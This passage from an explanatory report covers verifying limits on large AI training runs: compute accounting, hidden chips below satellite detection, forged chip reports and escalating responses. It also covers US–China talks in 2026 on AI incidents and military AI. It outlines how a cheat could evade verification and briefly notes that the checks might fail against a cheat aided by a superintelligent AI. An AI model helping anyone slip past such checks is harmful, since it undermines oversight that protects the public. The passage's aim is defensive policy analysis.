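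The 30 million unexplained hours are within the allowance for known chips. The scheme is weakest at detecting hidden chips, so a careful cheat would use those. The allowance for hidden chips equals about 4,000 of them working all year. They would use about 4 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection has been reliable, so the verifier has to look for them through supply records, whistleblowers and intelligence. Investigators might fail to trace about a million of the world's existing AI chips, and 4,000 is only 0.4% of those.

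If all the checks succeed, the verifier can conclude that the registered chips almost certainly did not do the run by themselves, and that a thorough search found no sign of enough hidden chips to complete it. Like the IAEA's "broader conclusion", this falls short of proof.

### When two kinds of evidence conflict

Suppose that for three weeks in August, signed reports show 2,000 of the chips idle while a power meter shows them busy. Technicians may have been running an undeclared stress test, somebody may have connected the meter to the wrong cable, or the company may have extracted the signing keys and forged the reports.

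Neither kind of evidence should automatically override the other. A second meter can show whether the first was faulty. If both meters agree, the signed reports are very probably wrong, because idle chips do not draw full power for three weeks. But the power reading does not prove that the chips were training a model, so the verifier can check the recorded traffic for signs of training.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond with increasing severity: ask for an explanation, investigate those chips, demand more intrusive checks on that cluster, ask for a temporary shutdown, and finally impose partial penalties. It helps to agree on these steps beforehand, when neither side knows who will be under suspicion.

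The disputed work comes to only about one million chip-hours, too little to matter. Forged reports would matter much more, because the verifier relies on the same kind of key for its evidence about the other 98,000 chips. If losing that evidence raised the unexplained share of customer service from 3% to 10%, the unexplained total would rise from 30 million to 72 million chip-hours, enough for the forbidden run. The verifier would then have to rely on taps, reruns and inspections until it knew how the keys had leaked.

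### Secrets, spying and speed

The most obvious political objection to verification is that it could expose secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures, model weights and code will be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A neutral data centre that releases only a yes or no would reveal very little, but the fixed program it runs cannot investigate anything unexpected. Human inspectors can, but they need to see more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work and then have their memories erased. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspections expose less. States have disclosed dangerous information before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

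**Verification hardware could be used for spying or sabotage.** A tap built by a rival might copy data or shut down a cluster at a critical moment. Both sides could agree on one simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample. This works better for simple devices than for advanced AI chips, which nobody can examine completely without destroying them. Publishing a design also helps cheats look for weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some of the checks secret.

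**AI may develop too fast for verification to keep up.** Better chips and algorithms will eventually make any fixed compute limit ineffective, so Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to give societies time to understand new abilities and prepare defences. Scher and Thiergart raise a harder problem: their mechanisms would probably not withstand a cheat helped by a superintelligent AI system. The only good answer is to have the scheme working before such a system exists.

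### Do the United States and China want it?

Many of the people building frontier models want at least the option of slowing down. In their July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication and stressed that the signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

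Some signatories had doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They still recommend developing verification technology faster, and extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. China might well see that lead as a reason to reject limits.

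The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

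Such a channel needs much less than a treaty on training runs would. But the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires either side to let the other check anything. Shortly before the leaders met again in November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

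Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The same week, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

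According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The understanding is also the kind of agreement that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. An inspector might confirm that a weapon has a button for human approval, but not that an officer will have the time or the authority to refuse.
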